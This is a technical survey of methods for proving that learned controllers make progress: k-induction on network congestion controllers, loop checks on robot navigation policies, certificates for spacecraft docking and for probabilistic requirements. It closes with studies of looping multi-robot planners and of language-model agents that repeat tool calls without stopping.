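A proof by k-induction is stronger than a proof of liveness because it also sets a deadline of k steps. The method therefore can't prove GF b for the robot whose waits at B keep doubling. It also fails for a robot whose attempts at B succeed only half the time, because the transition relation contains no probabilities and always allows a run with k failures in a row.

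### Controllers that never speed up

Custard and Aurora are learned congestion controllers, which decide how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Their inputs describe recent delays, losses and sending rates. A controller is in livelock if it is the only sender on a link and keeps sending at a fraction of the link's capacity.

Kazak and colleagues checked Custard for the simplest version of this livelock. They looked for a state in which the sending rate has been constant, all data has arrived without loss or added delay, and the network decides to keep the rate. On an otherwise empty link, the next state would be identical, and Custard would stay there forever. The solver proved in about a minute that no such state exists. It also found no counterexample when they allowed small differences between the sending and receiving rates.

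The result has two limits. Custard's original network used a smooth activation function that the solver could not handle, so Kazak and colleagues retrained it with ReLUs and verified the substitute, which earned similar rewards. They also checked only single-state loops, so a controller that alternately raises and lowers its rate, always far below capacity, would pass. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) instead uses a hand-written rule that makes Custard change its action after ten identical rounds.

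Eliyahu and colleagues built the tool whiRL to find longer loops and applied it to the congestion controller Aurora. Aurora has 48 hidden neurons and takes 30 inputs, which are three statistics for each of the last ten steps. They also replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs. A state counted as lacking progress if network conditions were excellent and Aurora did not raise its sending rate. The requirement is therefore that, infinitely often, conditions are less than excellent or Aurora raises its rate.

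The solver found a violation at k = 2. Despite excellent conditions, Aurora lowered its rate to the minimum and stayed there. More training did not help, since the requirements that the final network violated had not held after any of the seven training episodes. Those it met already held after the first episode. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward penalises a few bad situations heavily, so the network quickly learns to avoid those and never learns the rest.

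*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) introduced whiRL 2.0, which added k-induction. The tool alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, and raises k by 1 whenever neither gives an answer. Aurora, a congestion controller, suits k-induction because it should recover from any situation, so every state counts as an initial state and none is unreachable. The table also includes Pensieve, a 384-neuron controller that picks the resolution of each four-second piece of a streamed video.

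| Requirement | Bounded search (whiRL) | k-induction (whiRL 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, excellent conditions: eventually change the rate | no loop up to k = 10 | not reported |
| Aurora, excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | loop at k = 2 | proved at k = 2, in seconds |
| Aurora, heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | no loop up to k = 8; no answer within 24 hours for k = 9 or 10 | proved at k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |
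| Pensieve, fast downloads: eventually leave the lowest resolution | violated for every k from 2 to 8 | not reported |
| Pensieve, slow downloads: eventually stop choosing high resolutions | no violation for k from 2 to 8 | proved at k = 1, in about 20 minutes |

The k-induction proof in the third row, with k = 5, rules out loops of every length. The bounded search took hours for k = 7 and k = 8 and still did not rule out longer loops.

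The results in the second row contradict each other. Repeating a loop that has no rate increase gives a run of any length without one, so the k-induction query should be satisfiable for every k. Amir and colleagues write that they proved the requirement as the earlier paper had formulated it, and that the older tool had been unable to verify it. They don't mention the counterexample. They may have used a differently trained network, or proved the requirement in the first row, for which the older search had found no loop. As it stands, the proof is poor evidence that Aurora always speeds up again.

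### A video that ends and a queue of jobs

Pensieve's input includes the number of pieces left to download, which falls at every step. No state recurs, so a search for lassos finds nothing even if Pensieve behaves badly. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore dropped the loop condition and looked for long stretches without progress, starting from an initial state. For each k from 2 to 8, they found a video of 12 to 36 seconds that Pensieve streams at the lowest resolution after the first piece, even though every download is fast.

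The proof in the last row of the table covers only a narrow set of slow connections, those where the last eight downloads all took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. It shows that Pensieve does not choose the highest resolution in these cases.

DeepRM, a network with 20 neurons, assigns processors and memory to a queue of five jobs. Kazak and colleagues give "every job eventually gets scheduled" as an example of a liveness requirement, but all their checks of DeepRM concern single decisions. They explain that even a deadline for scheduling would require adding to the state how long ago the system last scheduled a job.

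Amir and colleagues found a bias in DeepRM. If the queue holds five identical jobs, the network prefers starting the second job to waiting, whatever the load on the machines, even when no resources are free. The solver proved this within seconds. Earlier work had presented such decisions as isolated counterexamples, but this proof covers every load. It does not show that the other four jobs starve, because it compares the second job only with waiting.

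The same study trained several copies of Aurora to similar average rewards and then searched for the conditions under which each fails to slow down. Some copies failed only if the worst recent loss statistic was at least twice the best one. For others, only the absolute size of the losses mattered. Policies with similar rewards can therefore behave differently on inputs outside their training data, so a solver can help choose between them.

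### 780 robots that looked equally good

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used verification to make this kind of choice. Their Turtlebot 3 robot has to reach a target without a map, using seven distance sensors spaced 30° apart and the target's direction and distance. The network has two layers of 16 neurons and three possible actions: move forward 5 cm, turn left 30° or turn right 30°.

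The researchers trained policies with three standard algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 from each. All 780 had reached the target in at least 96% of training attempts. The reward was 3 times the reduction in distance to the target minus 0.001 per step, with an extra +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. Since γ was 0.99, the discounted penalty for turning on the spot forever is only 0.1, a tenth of the collision penalty, which is a weak deterrent against livelock.

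Without a map of the arena, "the robot eventually reaches the target" is hard to express as a query, so Amir and colleagues checked a weaker requirement, that the robot never gets caught in a loop of turns on the spot. They looked for three such loops: alternating left and right turns, a full circle to the left and a full circle to the right. Each turn equals the angle between neighbouring sensors, so six of the seven readings shift to the next sensor and only one is new. The alternating loop therefore involves only eight distances, and 12 turns in one direction bring the robot back to where it started. Because the policy is deterministic, the robot then repeats the same turns forever. Each query also required at least one direction to be free, so a robot in a loop always had a way out.

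| Training algorithm | Policies with an alternating loop | Full-circle queries that found a loop | Policies that can collide in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 44.8% | 260 of 260 |
| Reinforce | 145 of 260 | 30.7% | 256 of 260 |
| PPO | 214 of 259 | 12.4% | 236 of 260 |

Only two of the 780 policies, both trained with PPO, passed all three collision checks and all three loop checks. The collision checks eliminated 752, and the loop checks eliminated 26 of the remaining 28. Tests on a real robot confirmed that the flawed policies collide and loop.

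The percentages in the third column exclude queries that did not finish within the 12-hour limit. Queries for the alternating loop need two copies of the network and usually took minutes. Queries for the full circles, which have 12 steps, need 12 copies, and about 450 of these 1,560 queries ran out of time even with only 32 neurons.

A failed check means that some combination of sensor readings starts a loop, but that combination may be rare, so the robot may not get stuck often. In one simulated example, the robot turned left and right forever in open space, but when the researchers added an obstacle to its left, it drove to the target. A robot that passes all three checks could still drive in circles around an obstacle without reaching the target, like the bicycle that circled its starting point, because the checks cover only loops without a forward step.

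More training sometimes brought loops back. Each algorithm's 260 policies came from 52 random starting points, with five policies saved from each at different stages of training. Amir and colleagues counted how often a policy had no full-circle loops but a later policy from the same starting point did. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO.

They also compared the solver with a much faster method that follows the network's gradients towards bad behaviour. For collisions, the solver found 2,126 violations and the gradient method found 1,421. The gradient method also cannot prove that no violations exist.

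### Docking a spacecraft

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a small spacecraft makes progress towards a target spacecraft with which it has to dock. Its state consists of two coordinates and two velocities. The liveness requirement is that it eventually enters a square of 0.7 m around the target.

The spacecraft sometimes has to move away from the target first, for example to turn round, so one cannot prove this by showing that the distance keeps falling. Mandal and colleagues therefore weakened the requirement to "the spacecraft eventually starts moving towards the target". They looked for a k such that, after k steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount ε. To keep the formulas linear, they measured distance as |x| + |y| and speed in the same way.

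If this holds in every state, the weakened requirement follows. If the distance never fell again, the speed would have to keep falling by ε until it became negative, which is impossible. The distance must therefore fall at some point. This is a simple proof with a ranking function, a quantity that can't fall forever.

The original controller had two layers of 256 neurons. Verification took very long, and for many parts of the state space the solver found counterexamples at every k that the researchers tried. In one, the spacecraft started about 0.7 m from the target and moved steadily away for many steps before it turned round. Mandal and colleagues then redesigned the controller to make verification easier:

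- They cut each layer to 20 neurons and switched to ReLUs.
- They removed two inputs, the current speed and the speed limit.
- They rewarded reductions in |x| + |y|, the same distance that the proof uses.
- In training, the spacecraft started within 5 m of the target, not within 150 m.

They divided a 50 m by 50 m area into 25 squares and tried each k from 1 to 20 in order, with a limit of 1.4 hours per query. They split squares that took too long into smaller ones, which gave 71 regions. The solver proved the property in all 71. The largest k was 12 and the median was 3. Half of the regions took less than two seconds, and the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest.

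A spacecraft can satisfy the weakened requirement without ever docking. If it circles the target, fast when near and slow when far away, it is always about to get closer or slow down. The researchers state a second property that would rule this out, which requires a spacecraft that has started to approach to always get closer by at least ε within some number of steps. They left its proof to future work. The argument also needs the condition to hold in every state that a run visits, but the queries cover only the 50 m square and velocities of up to 0.2 m/s in each direction, so the proof does not apply to runs that leave this range.

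Mandal and colleagues also tried to find loops by dividing the state space into cells. They drew an arrow from one cell to another if the solver found that the spacecraft could make that move in one step. If the arrows form no cycle and none leads out of the area, every run must end at the target. But the graph contained cycles, and they found longer ones as they made the cells smaller. Such a cycle may not be a real loop, because the point where one arrow enters a cell may differ from the point where the next arrow leaves it. Their most complete result for docking came instead from training a certificate function together with the controller.

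### Longer runs by 2026

A k-induction query has to cover every starting point. Other tools start from a limited set of initial states and compute, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could be in. If that region lies entirely inside the goal at some step, every run has reached the goal by then. The regions are usually larger than the set of states the system can actually reach, because each step adds approximation error, so a failed check does not mean the controller fails to reach the goal.

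In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett compared six such tools on 12 standard problems with 10 to 50 steps. Their own tool, CLIPPER, computes bounds for the network and the environment together on graphics processors, and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Four of the 12 specifications were false, and CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, more than any other tool. For a simulated vehicle over 50 steps, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with about 4.5 hours for a solver from 2022 and 13 seconds for another tool, CORA.

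None of the six tools could prove the docking problem over 40 steps or a quadrotor problem over 50 steps. These checks also replace liveness with a deadline, requiring the controller to reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. To get GF goal from such a proof, a designer would also have to show that every state that can follow a goal state is an allowed initial state, so that the proof applies again.

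## Proof certificates that a policy keeps making progress, 2024 to 2026

To check a run of 50 steps, a solver must analyze 50 linked copies of the policy's network. A certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state, avoids most of this work. If the number changes in the right way at every step, then every infinite run makes progress. To check this condition, the solver needs only one copy of the policy and the certificate's values before and after the step.

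The oldest certificate for liveness is the ranking function, a number that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. For a robot that counts the steps w since it last served B and serves B again when w reaches 4, one such function is 4 − w. It falls by 1 whenever the robot serves A and is never negative, so the robot must eventually serve B. Serving B resets the function to 4, which is harmless because serving B is the progress that the requirement demands. If the same robot starts at w = 10, where it serves A forever, no ranking function exists, because that state leads back to itself and a number cannot be lower than itself. Every lasso without progress rules out a ranking function in the same way.

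A requirement such as FG a allows only finitely many steps without a. *Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) gives conditions under which a function certifies this for systems without randomness. The function must have a lower bound, never rise, and fall by at least a fixed amount at each visit to the unwanted states. If it starts at 10, cannot go below 0 and falls by at least 2 per visit, there are at most five visits.

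They also warn against splitting the unwanted states into groups and finding a separate ranking function for each. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a left and a right room. One function is 1 in the left room and 0 in the right, and the other has the opposite values. Every move lowers one of the two functions, yet the robot is in livelock. Comparing each state with all later states of the run avoids this mistake, because after two moves the robot is back where it started and neither function is lower.

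### Docking a spacecraft

In the previous section, a solver proved only that a learned spacecraft controller eventually starts to approach its target. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, proved docking itself. They trained a second network, V, to satisfy three conditions for some constants α > β and ε > 0:

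- V is at most β at every starting state;
- V is at least α at every unsafe state;
- wherever V is at most β and the spacecraft has not docked, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

V never rises above β on the way to the target, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. V also has a lower bound, so it cannot fall forever, and the spacecraft must dock. V combines a barrier around the unsafe states with a Lyapunov function. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) compares a Lyapunov function to stored energy that drains as a system settles.

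The learner adjusts the controller and V together until no sampled state violates a condition. A solver then searches all states for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds nearby points to the training data and resumes training. The loop ends when the solver proves that no violation exists. The controller again had two layers of 20 neurons, and V had two layers of 30.

Even so, a plain certificate succeeded in only one trial within the 12-hour limit, for the smallest starting area. Mandal and colleagues fixed V by hand in the docked and unsafe states, so that the network had to learn only the values in between. This worked for starting squares up to 6 m wide. They also divided the journey into stages. The first controller docks from a small square. Each later one starts from a larger square and only has to reach a state from which the previous certificate guarantees docking. With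 five stages, they proved docking from a square 22 m wide in just over 5.7 hours.

The proof gives a very loose upper limit on docking time. ε was 10⁻⁷, so if V had to fall by one unit in total, the conditions would allow ten million steps. In simulation, most of the controllers the researchers tried docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The proof covers only the first docking, so it would not show that a spacecraft docks repeatedly.

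### Falling on average

The spacecraft model is deterministic. When outcomes are random, requiring the certificate's value to decrease at every step is too strict. A robot whose attempts to serve B fail half the time may fail ten times in a row, which is also why k-induction fails. The value only needs to decrease on average. Let W be 2 while the robot is still trying and 0 once it has served B. After one attempt, W is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected value is 1, a decrease of 1.

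A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its current value. If W is never negative and is expected to fall by at least ε at every step until the goal, the expected number of steps to the goal is at most W's starting value divided by ε, because the expected total fall cannot exceed that starting value. For this robot the bound is 2, which is also the true average.

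Abate, Giacobbe and Roy extended such certificates to all LTL requirements in 2024. They used Streett automata, which have one or more pairs (A, B) of sets of states. The automaton accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. For GF b, A contains every state and B contains the states with b. For FG a, A contains the states without a and B is empty. For G(request → F answer), A contains the states in which a request is waiting and B contains those in which the system has just answered.

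Each pair needs its own function W. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, state the conditions for a fixed policy. There must be a set of states I, on which W is never negative, and a number ε > 0 such that:

1. The run starts in I with probability 1.
2. From every state in I, the next state is in I with probability 1.
3. In every state of I that is in A but not in B, the expected next value of W is at most W − ε.
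4. In every state of I that is in neither A nor B, the expected next value of W is at most W.

W can increase by any amount in B. Between visits to B, W never rises on average, and each visit to A lowers it by at least ε on average. The expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is therefore at most W/ε. So with probability 1, a run that keeps visiting A also keeps returning to B.

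Suppose a server has three states, "idle", "waiting" and "answered". In "idle", a request arrives with probability 1/2 at each step, and otherwise the server stays idle. In "waiting", the server answers the request with probability 1/4 at each step, and otherwise the request keeps waiting. After "answered", the server returns to "idle". A contains only "waiting" and B only "answered". Let I contain all three states, so the first two conditions hold. Let ε = 1, and let W be 4 in "idle" and "waiting" and 0 in "answered". In "waiting", the expected next value of W is ¾ · 4 + ¼ · 0 = 3, which is 4 − ε, as required. In "idle", it is ½ · 4 + ½ · 4 = 4, which is no higher than the current value. The certificate is therefore valid, and its upper bound of 4 steps on the average wait equals the actual average.

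A server that never answers stays in "waiting" with probability 1. The expected next value of W then equals its current value instead of falling by at least ε, so no function can certify this server.

### Probabilities below 1

These conditions prove that a requirement holds with probability 1, but many useful policies have a small chance of failure. For those policies, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) combines two functions. One proves that the run probably stays inside a good region, and the other proves that, with probability 1, a run that stays there takes accepting steps infinitely often.

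Their running example is a number x that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a random amount between −2 and 1, which lowers x by ½ on average. Once x exceeds 100, it never changes again. The requirement is GF(x ≤ 0). As with any pure liveness requirement, the automaton cannot record getting stuck above 100 as a failure. The second function must fall on average wherever x is above 0 in the good region. It cannot fall where x is stuck, so the good region must exclude those states.

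The first function is −9 + (5/16)x, and the good region is where it is negative, which means x below 28.8. At the start, the function is below −8. It falls by 5/32 per step on average, and its possible changes in one step span a range of less than 1. A known theorem about such processes limits the probability that it ever reaches 0 to

e^(−8 · 8 · 5/32) = e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

So x returns to 0 or below infinitely often with probability at least 0.9999.

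A program found this certificate automatically by solving for its unknown coefficients. Henzinger and colleagues ran the program on eleven problems, all one-dimensional random walks, and it took less than three minutes on each. Five of the problems also required finding a controller. The method requires polynomial formulas for the environment and the controller, which excludes ordinary neural-network policies.

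### True requirements without a certificate

The supermartingale certificates above are sound, meaning that every certificate is a valid proof, but not complete, meaning that a policy that meets the requirement may have no certificate. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their certificate.

Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy (2026), in *Complete ω-regular Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and wins or loses 1 dollar on each toss of a fair coin. A gambler in debt can borrow without limit, but the coin then favours the casino. The casino wants to know whether every gambler eventually stays in debt forever, and with probability 1 this happens. The fair game always reaches −1 eventually, and from there the gambler may never recover. If the probability of winning a toss while in debt is 0.45, the probability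 of ever getting out of debt from −1 is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. With probability 1, the gambler therefore recovers only finitely many times.

Yet no Streett supermartingale proves it. The pair has "not in debt" as A and an empty B, so a certificate would limit the expected number of steps spent out of debt to a finite W/ε. But in a fair game, the expected time to reach −1 is infinite.

The new method looks for a region J outside A from which the probability of ever returning to A stays below some fixed number under 1. In the casino, J is debt and the number is 0.82. A run that switched between J and A infinitely often would have to return from J infinitely often, which has probability 0. It remains to prove that the run always reaches B or J. For this, it is enough that W never rises on average and always has some minimum chance of falling by some minimum amount, even if it doesn't fall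 on average. Both minimums may shrink as W grows. When the gambler has w dollars and is not in debt, let W be w + 1. The expected change is 0, but W falls by 1 with probability 1/2 at every step.

Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy prove that this method is complete for requirements that hold with probability 1. If a requirement holds with a lower probability p, certificates can prove a probability arbitrarily close to p. Both results assume that the policy is fixed, that the transition probabilities do not change over time, and that the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last assumption excludes exact positions and speeds, which vary continuously. The region J always exists for continuous states too, but there is not yet a complete method for proving that a run reaches it. The theorem guarantees only that a certificate exists, and automating the search for one is future work.

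### The value function as a certificate

Reinforcement learning already produces a value function V, the expected discounted return from each state, which rises as a reward gets closer. In May 2026, Abate and colleagues proved that, with suitable rewards, a constant minus V is a Streett supermartingale for a policy that meets the requirement.

C − V falls on average because of the discount factor. In a state without a reward, the Bellman equation is V = γ · (average of V over the next states), so the average next value is V/γ, which is higher than V. In the earlier translations, discounting could make a learner prefer a risky route to a certain but slower one. That cannot happen here because the policy is already fixed, and the discount only has to make V differ between successive states. In a livelock, V stays at 0, so C − V does not fall and the certificate fails, as it should. The surrogate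 reward with two discount factors would also make C − V fall, but by far less.

The arrival reward, the simpler of their two designs, gives 1 in each state of B. It also gives 1 in states from which the run will certainly never visit A or B again, because such a run has satisfied the pair. All other states earn 0. The constant C is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return, so C − V is never negative.

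For requirements like GF b, A contains every state, so the extra case never occurs and the designer needs to know only B. The same is true of any policy trained on a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. For requirements like FG a, the extra case is needed. In an example from Abate and colleagues, a number x starts at 100, and at each step the policy halves it and noise shifts it by up to 0.1 in either direction. x must settle between −1 and 1 for good without first falling below −1. After seven steps, x is at most 100/128 + 0.2 = 0.98, and it stays in the band from then on. With γ = 0.99, V is 100 in the settled states, so W is 0 there. At the start, V is 100 · 0.99⁷ = 93.2 and W is 6.8. W then falls by between 0.94 and 1 at each step until it reaches 0.

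Finding the states from which a run never returns to A or B is generally unrealistic, as Abate and colleagues note. Their other design, the penalty reward, needs only the automaton. It gives r_B in each state of B, −r_A in each state that is in A but not in B, and 0 elsewhere. Rewards and penalties are followed by a discount of γ, and steps with neither are not discounted. The constant C is r_B/(1 − γ). The ratio of the two amounts has to satisfy

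r_B / r_A ≥ (1/γ^(H+1) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where H is an upper limit on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B. In a state with a penalty, W falls on average by r_A + (1 − γ) · (average next V). If penalties could pile up without limit, V might become so negative that this sum reached 0.

The table applies both designs to the three-state server with γ = 0.9. Here H is 4, so the ratio must be at least 6.94, and the penalty reward uses r_B = 7 and r_A = 1.

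| State | Arrival reward: V | W = 10 − V | Expected next W | Penalty reward: V | W = 70 − V | Expected next W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.16 | 8.84 | 8.72 | 4.69 | 65.31 | 65.31 |
| Waiting (A) | 1.41 | 8.59 | 8.43 | 4.69 | 65.31 | 63.67 |
| Answered (B) | 2.04 | 7.96 | 8.84 | 11.22 | 58.78 | 65.31 |

Both functions pass. W falls on average in "waiting", does not rise in "idle", and rises in "answered". With the arrival reward, W/ε limits the average wait to 8.59/0.157, or about 55 steps, which is much looser than the limit of 4 from the hand-built certificate. Subtracting 7.96 from all three values of W keeps them non-negative, leaves the differences between them unchanged, and lowers the limit to 4.

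The penalty reward leaves some steps undiscounted, so the Bellman equation again does not determine the values of states in a closed loop without rewards. In the halved-number example, the settled states form such a loop, so a learner has to set their value to 0 explicitly.

### Waits without a common limit

Both theorems assume the same limit on the expected wait for all the relevant states. With the arrival reward, a limit of H steps guarantees an expected fall of at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1). For γ = 0.9, this is about 0.04 if H is 10 and 0.000003 if H is 100. If the expected wait can grow without limit, the fall can come arbitrarily close to 0, so no single ε works for all states.

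The robot that serves B at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies GF b, but C − V is not a certificate for it. The number of steps left until the next service of B is a certificate, because it falls by 1 at each step until then. A Streett supermartingale requires the expected number of visits to A to be finite from each state, but it doesn't require one limit that holds for all states. In a finite environment this difference disappears, because the largest of finitely many finite waits is a limit for all of them. In an infinite environment, C − V can fail either because the policy starves B or only because it sometimes makes B wait very long.

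### Tests on a grid

Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid with walls. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6, and the robot can also stay in place. They used eight requirements, from F b to GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬h, the two-station requirement with forbidden cells. For each requirement, they used one policy that meets it with probability 1 and one that does not.

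They computed the value functions exactly, by solving the Bellman equations with the known transition probabilities, and then checked the conditions at every state the policy could reach. All eight good policies passed and all eight bad ones failed. The model checker PRISM confirmed these results. The bad policies satisfied their requirements with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83, so the check rejected even a policy that usually succeeds.

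This confirms the theorems but does not yet make certificates easier to find. PRISM can already decide the question on a grid of this size, and the value functions were not learned from experience. Abate and colleagues left continuous environments for future work; there, a neural network would have to approximate V. They wrote in May 2026 that no method yet learned supermartingale certificates from data for all LTL requirements, although methods existed for narrower tasks such as reaching a goal safely.

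Learning errors matter because the guaranteed fall per step is small. With γ = 0.99 and expected waits of up to 500 steps, it is about 0.00007, while W can be as high as 100. An estimate whose errors are slightly larger than the fall can fail the check even if the policy is right. Errors cannot make a bad policy pass if the check covers every state in I, because the conditions prove the requirement for any function that satisfies them, however it was obtained. For a network, a solver has to prove the conditions over the whole region, as in the spacecraft study, and must now also handle an average over random outcomes. Abate describes an alternative that replaces the solver with the training samples, which takes less computation but gives only a statistical guarantee. Someone also has to supply the set I, which on the grid took only a search of the reachable states.

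Even a perfect check only shows that the certificate holds for a model of the environment. Modest errors in the model may not matter. If the server answers with probability 1/5 per step instead of 1/4, the expected next value of the hand-built W in "waiting" is 3.2, still 0.8 below its current value. Omitting an event is more dangerous. Suppose the real server has a one in 100 million chance of jamming permanently at each step with a request waiting. The certificate remains valid for the model without jams, but because requests keep coming, the real server eventually jams with probability 1, and the last request waits forever.

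## Loops in robot teams and language-model agents, and stopping them at run time

The proofs in the previous section assume that everything outside the policy follows fixed probabilities. When several robots with learned policies share a floor, each robot is part of the others' environment. A policy that always makes progress when one robot runs it alone can livelock when two robots run it together.

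### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two robots drive towards each other in the same lane of a two-lane corridor. Both use the same deterministic policy: drive forward if the cell ahead is free, and change lanes if it is not. When they meet, both change lanes at the same moment and face each other again. They then both change back, and repeat this forever. If one robot were parked, the other would change lanes once and drive past. A solver that checks one network among fixed obstacles, as in the Turtlebot study, would therefore miss this loop.

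Adding memory does not help if the policy treats mirror images alike. The robots start with mirror-image observations and identical memories, so they take mirror-image actions and still have identical memories at every later step. Something has to make them differ. *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (Yu and Dimarogonas, 2021) uses a rule that assigns a planning order to each pair of neighbouring robots in conflict, though its robots plan their motions and do not learn them. A policy can also treat left and right differently, for example by waiting if the free lane is on the left. In the corridor, that lane is on one robot's left and the other's right, so only one robot waits.

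Randomness also breaks the tie. Suppose each blocked robot changes lanes with probability q and otherwise waits. The standoff ends when exactly one changes lanes, which has probability 2q(1 − q) at each step. With q = 1/2, it lasts two steps on average, and the probability that it lasts more than 20 steps is about one in a million. With q = 0.99 it lasts about 50 steps on average, and with q = 1 it never ends. If the robots sample their actions during training but always take the most probable one afterwards, any q above 1/2 becomes q = 1, so a standoff that was brief in training can become permanent.

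### Oscillation in learned path-finding

*Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* presents LaGAT, a planner that moves a team of agents across a grid, each to its own goal cell, without collisions. A neural network ranks each agent's possible moves. The network learned by imitating the paths of a search program called lacam3, not from rewards. Choosing moves deterministically often causes agents to oscillate between two cells. Sampling moves at random makes this less likely but leads to worse moves, so the researchers kept the deterministic choice and added a check for loops.

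LaGAT searches through joint positions (the cells of all the agents) and never adds the same one twice, so the whole team cannot loop. But a single agent can still oscillate while the others keep moving, because each step produces a new joint position. Eighty agents on an empty 20 × 20 grid have more than 10²⁰⁰ joint positions, so the search could continue for an impractically long time while that agent starves.

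LaGAT's check compares each agent's new cell with its cell two steps earlier, and sometimes three. It flags an agent that has not reached its goal if the agent is in the same cell with the same agents next to it. The search then returns to the earlier joint position, and from there the flagged agent ignores the network and ranks its moves by distance to its goal. Because there are finitely many agents, the search can make only finitely many such corrections at each joint position. The researchers use this to prove that LaGAT finds a solution whenever one exists.

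The check can flag an agent that is right to wait in a queue, but a flagged agent loses only the network's advice. The check would also miss an agent that circles through four cells, because it does not look back far enough.

On the most crowded version of a map with random obstacles, LaGAT solved 30 of 32 problems (93.75%) within 30 seconds, and lacam3 solved 24 (75%). This compares two complete planners and does not measure the effect of the loop check. The researchers also removed LaGAT's components one at a time on three dense maps and found that the loop check contributed significantly to shorter total travel times. LaGAT can undo a loop before any agent has moved, which a robot already in motion cannot do.

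Learned coordination can still be worthwhile. In the thesis on mobile robots, policies trained together and then run separately outperformed rule-based methods in complex, congested environments. In simpler or roomier environments, the rule-based methods remained competitive and required less computation.

### Language-model agents that do not stop

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly. The model chooses a tool, such as a web search, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This continues until the model gives a final answer. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 use such an open-ended loop. The loops in the studies below are examples of livelock, but they are not evidence of a faulty translation from logic to rewards, because the agents were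 not trained on LTL objectives.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for what they call infinite agentic loops. Their tool draws a graph of each program's loops, model calls, tool calls and updates to stored text, including connections that agent frameworks create implicitly. It then looks for reachable cycles that repeat something costly or keep adding to the stored text, and that have no effective limit. The tool found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed down to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed each one and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the tool missed.

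A confirmed loop can have several causes:

| Cause | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 68 | 47 |
| Tool results decide whether to retry | 28 | 18 |
| The model's output decides when to stop | 26 | 19 |
| No exit from the loop | 23 | 17 |
| Workflow cycle without a verified limit | 21 | 15 |
| Stored text grows with each round | 19 | 14 |
| Tools start the agent again | 17 | 11 |

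One of the confirmed programs prompts a model for a plan. If it cannot parse the answer, it discards the error message and tries again, with no limit on retries. If it sends the same prompt each time and the model always gives its most probable answer, the program gets the same unusable plan forever, looping much like the two robots in the corridor. Another program responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calling the model again, also without a limit.

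Hou and colleagues counted loops that could continue forever, but did not run the agents to see whether any did. Such a loop resembles an end component without an accepting transition, since a run can stay there but need not. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher, because the researchers found seven loops that their tool had missed when they reviewed alerts from two other methods. They also excluded agents whose lack of progress is not visible in the code, such as one that keeps running different but useless searches.

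Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did run agents in a small test, also from July 2026. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, they gave seven models four tasks, with at most ten turns each. Two tasks were ethical dilemmas, such as changing a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child. One was a request to delete a patient's record for fun, and one was a legitimate request to calculate an average profit. The researchers counted a livelock if an agent made the same tool call at least three times in a row.

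When the agents went straight from a brief plan to calling tools, 9 of the 28 episodes were livelocks. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 had three each, Qwen-2.5 had two and DeepSeek-V3 had one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B had none. Only one of the nine livelocks was on the legitimate task. In one run the researchers describe, an agent calculated the correct average early but kept reading the file and recalculating until it ran out of turns.

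One episode per model and task is too few to estimate how often any model loops. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about those in use in late 2026. The criterion is crude because three identical calls may be a sensible way to wait for a file to change, while an agent that alternates between two useless calls never meets it. The conversation also grows with each call, so the model never reads exactly the same input twice. Three identical calls are therefore not a lasso and do not prove that a fourth will follow.

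### Step limits

A step limit guarantees that a run ends, but a livelocked agent still leaves its task unfinished, and the limit may also stop an agent that is only slow. Suppose an agent finishes with probability 0.1 at each turn, so that it needs ten turns on average. It finishes 65% of the time with a limit of ten turns and 99% of the time with a limit of 44. But a stuck agent always uses the full limit. If each turn adds the same amount of text and the model rereads all the text so far at every turn, 44 turns require 18 times as much reading as 10.

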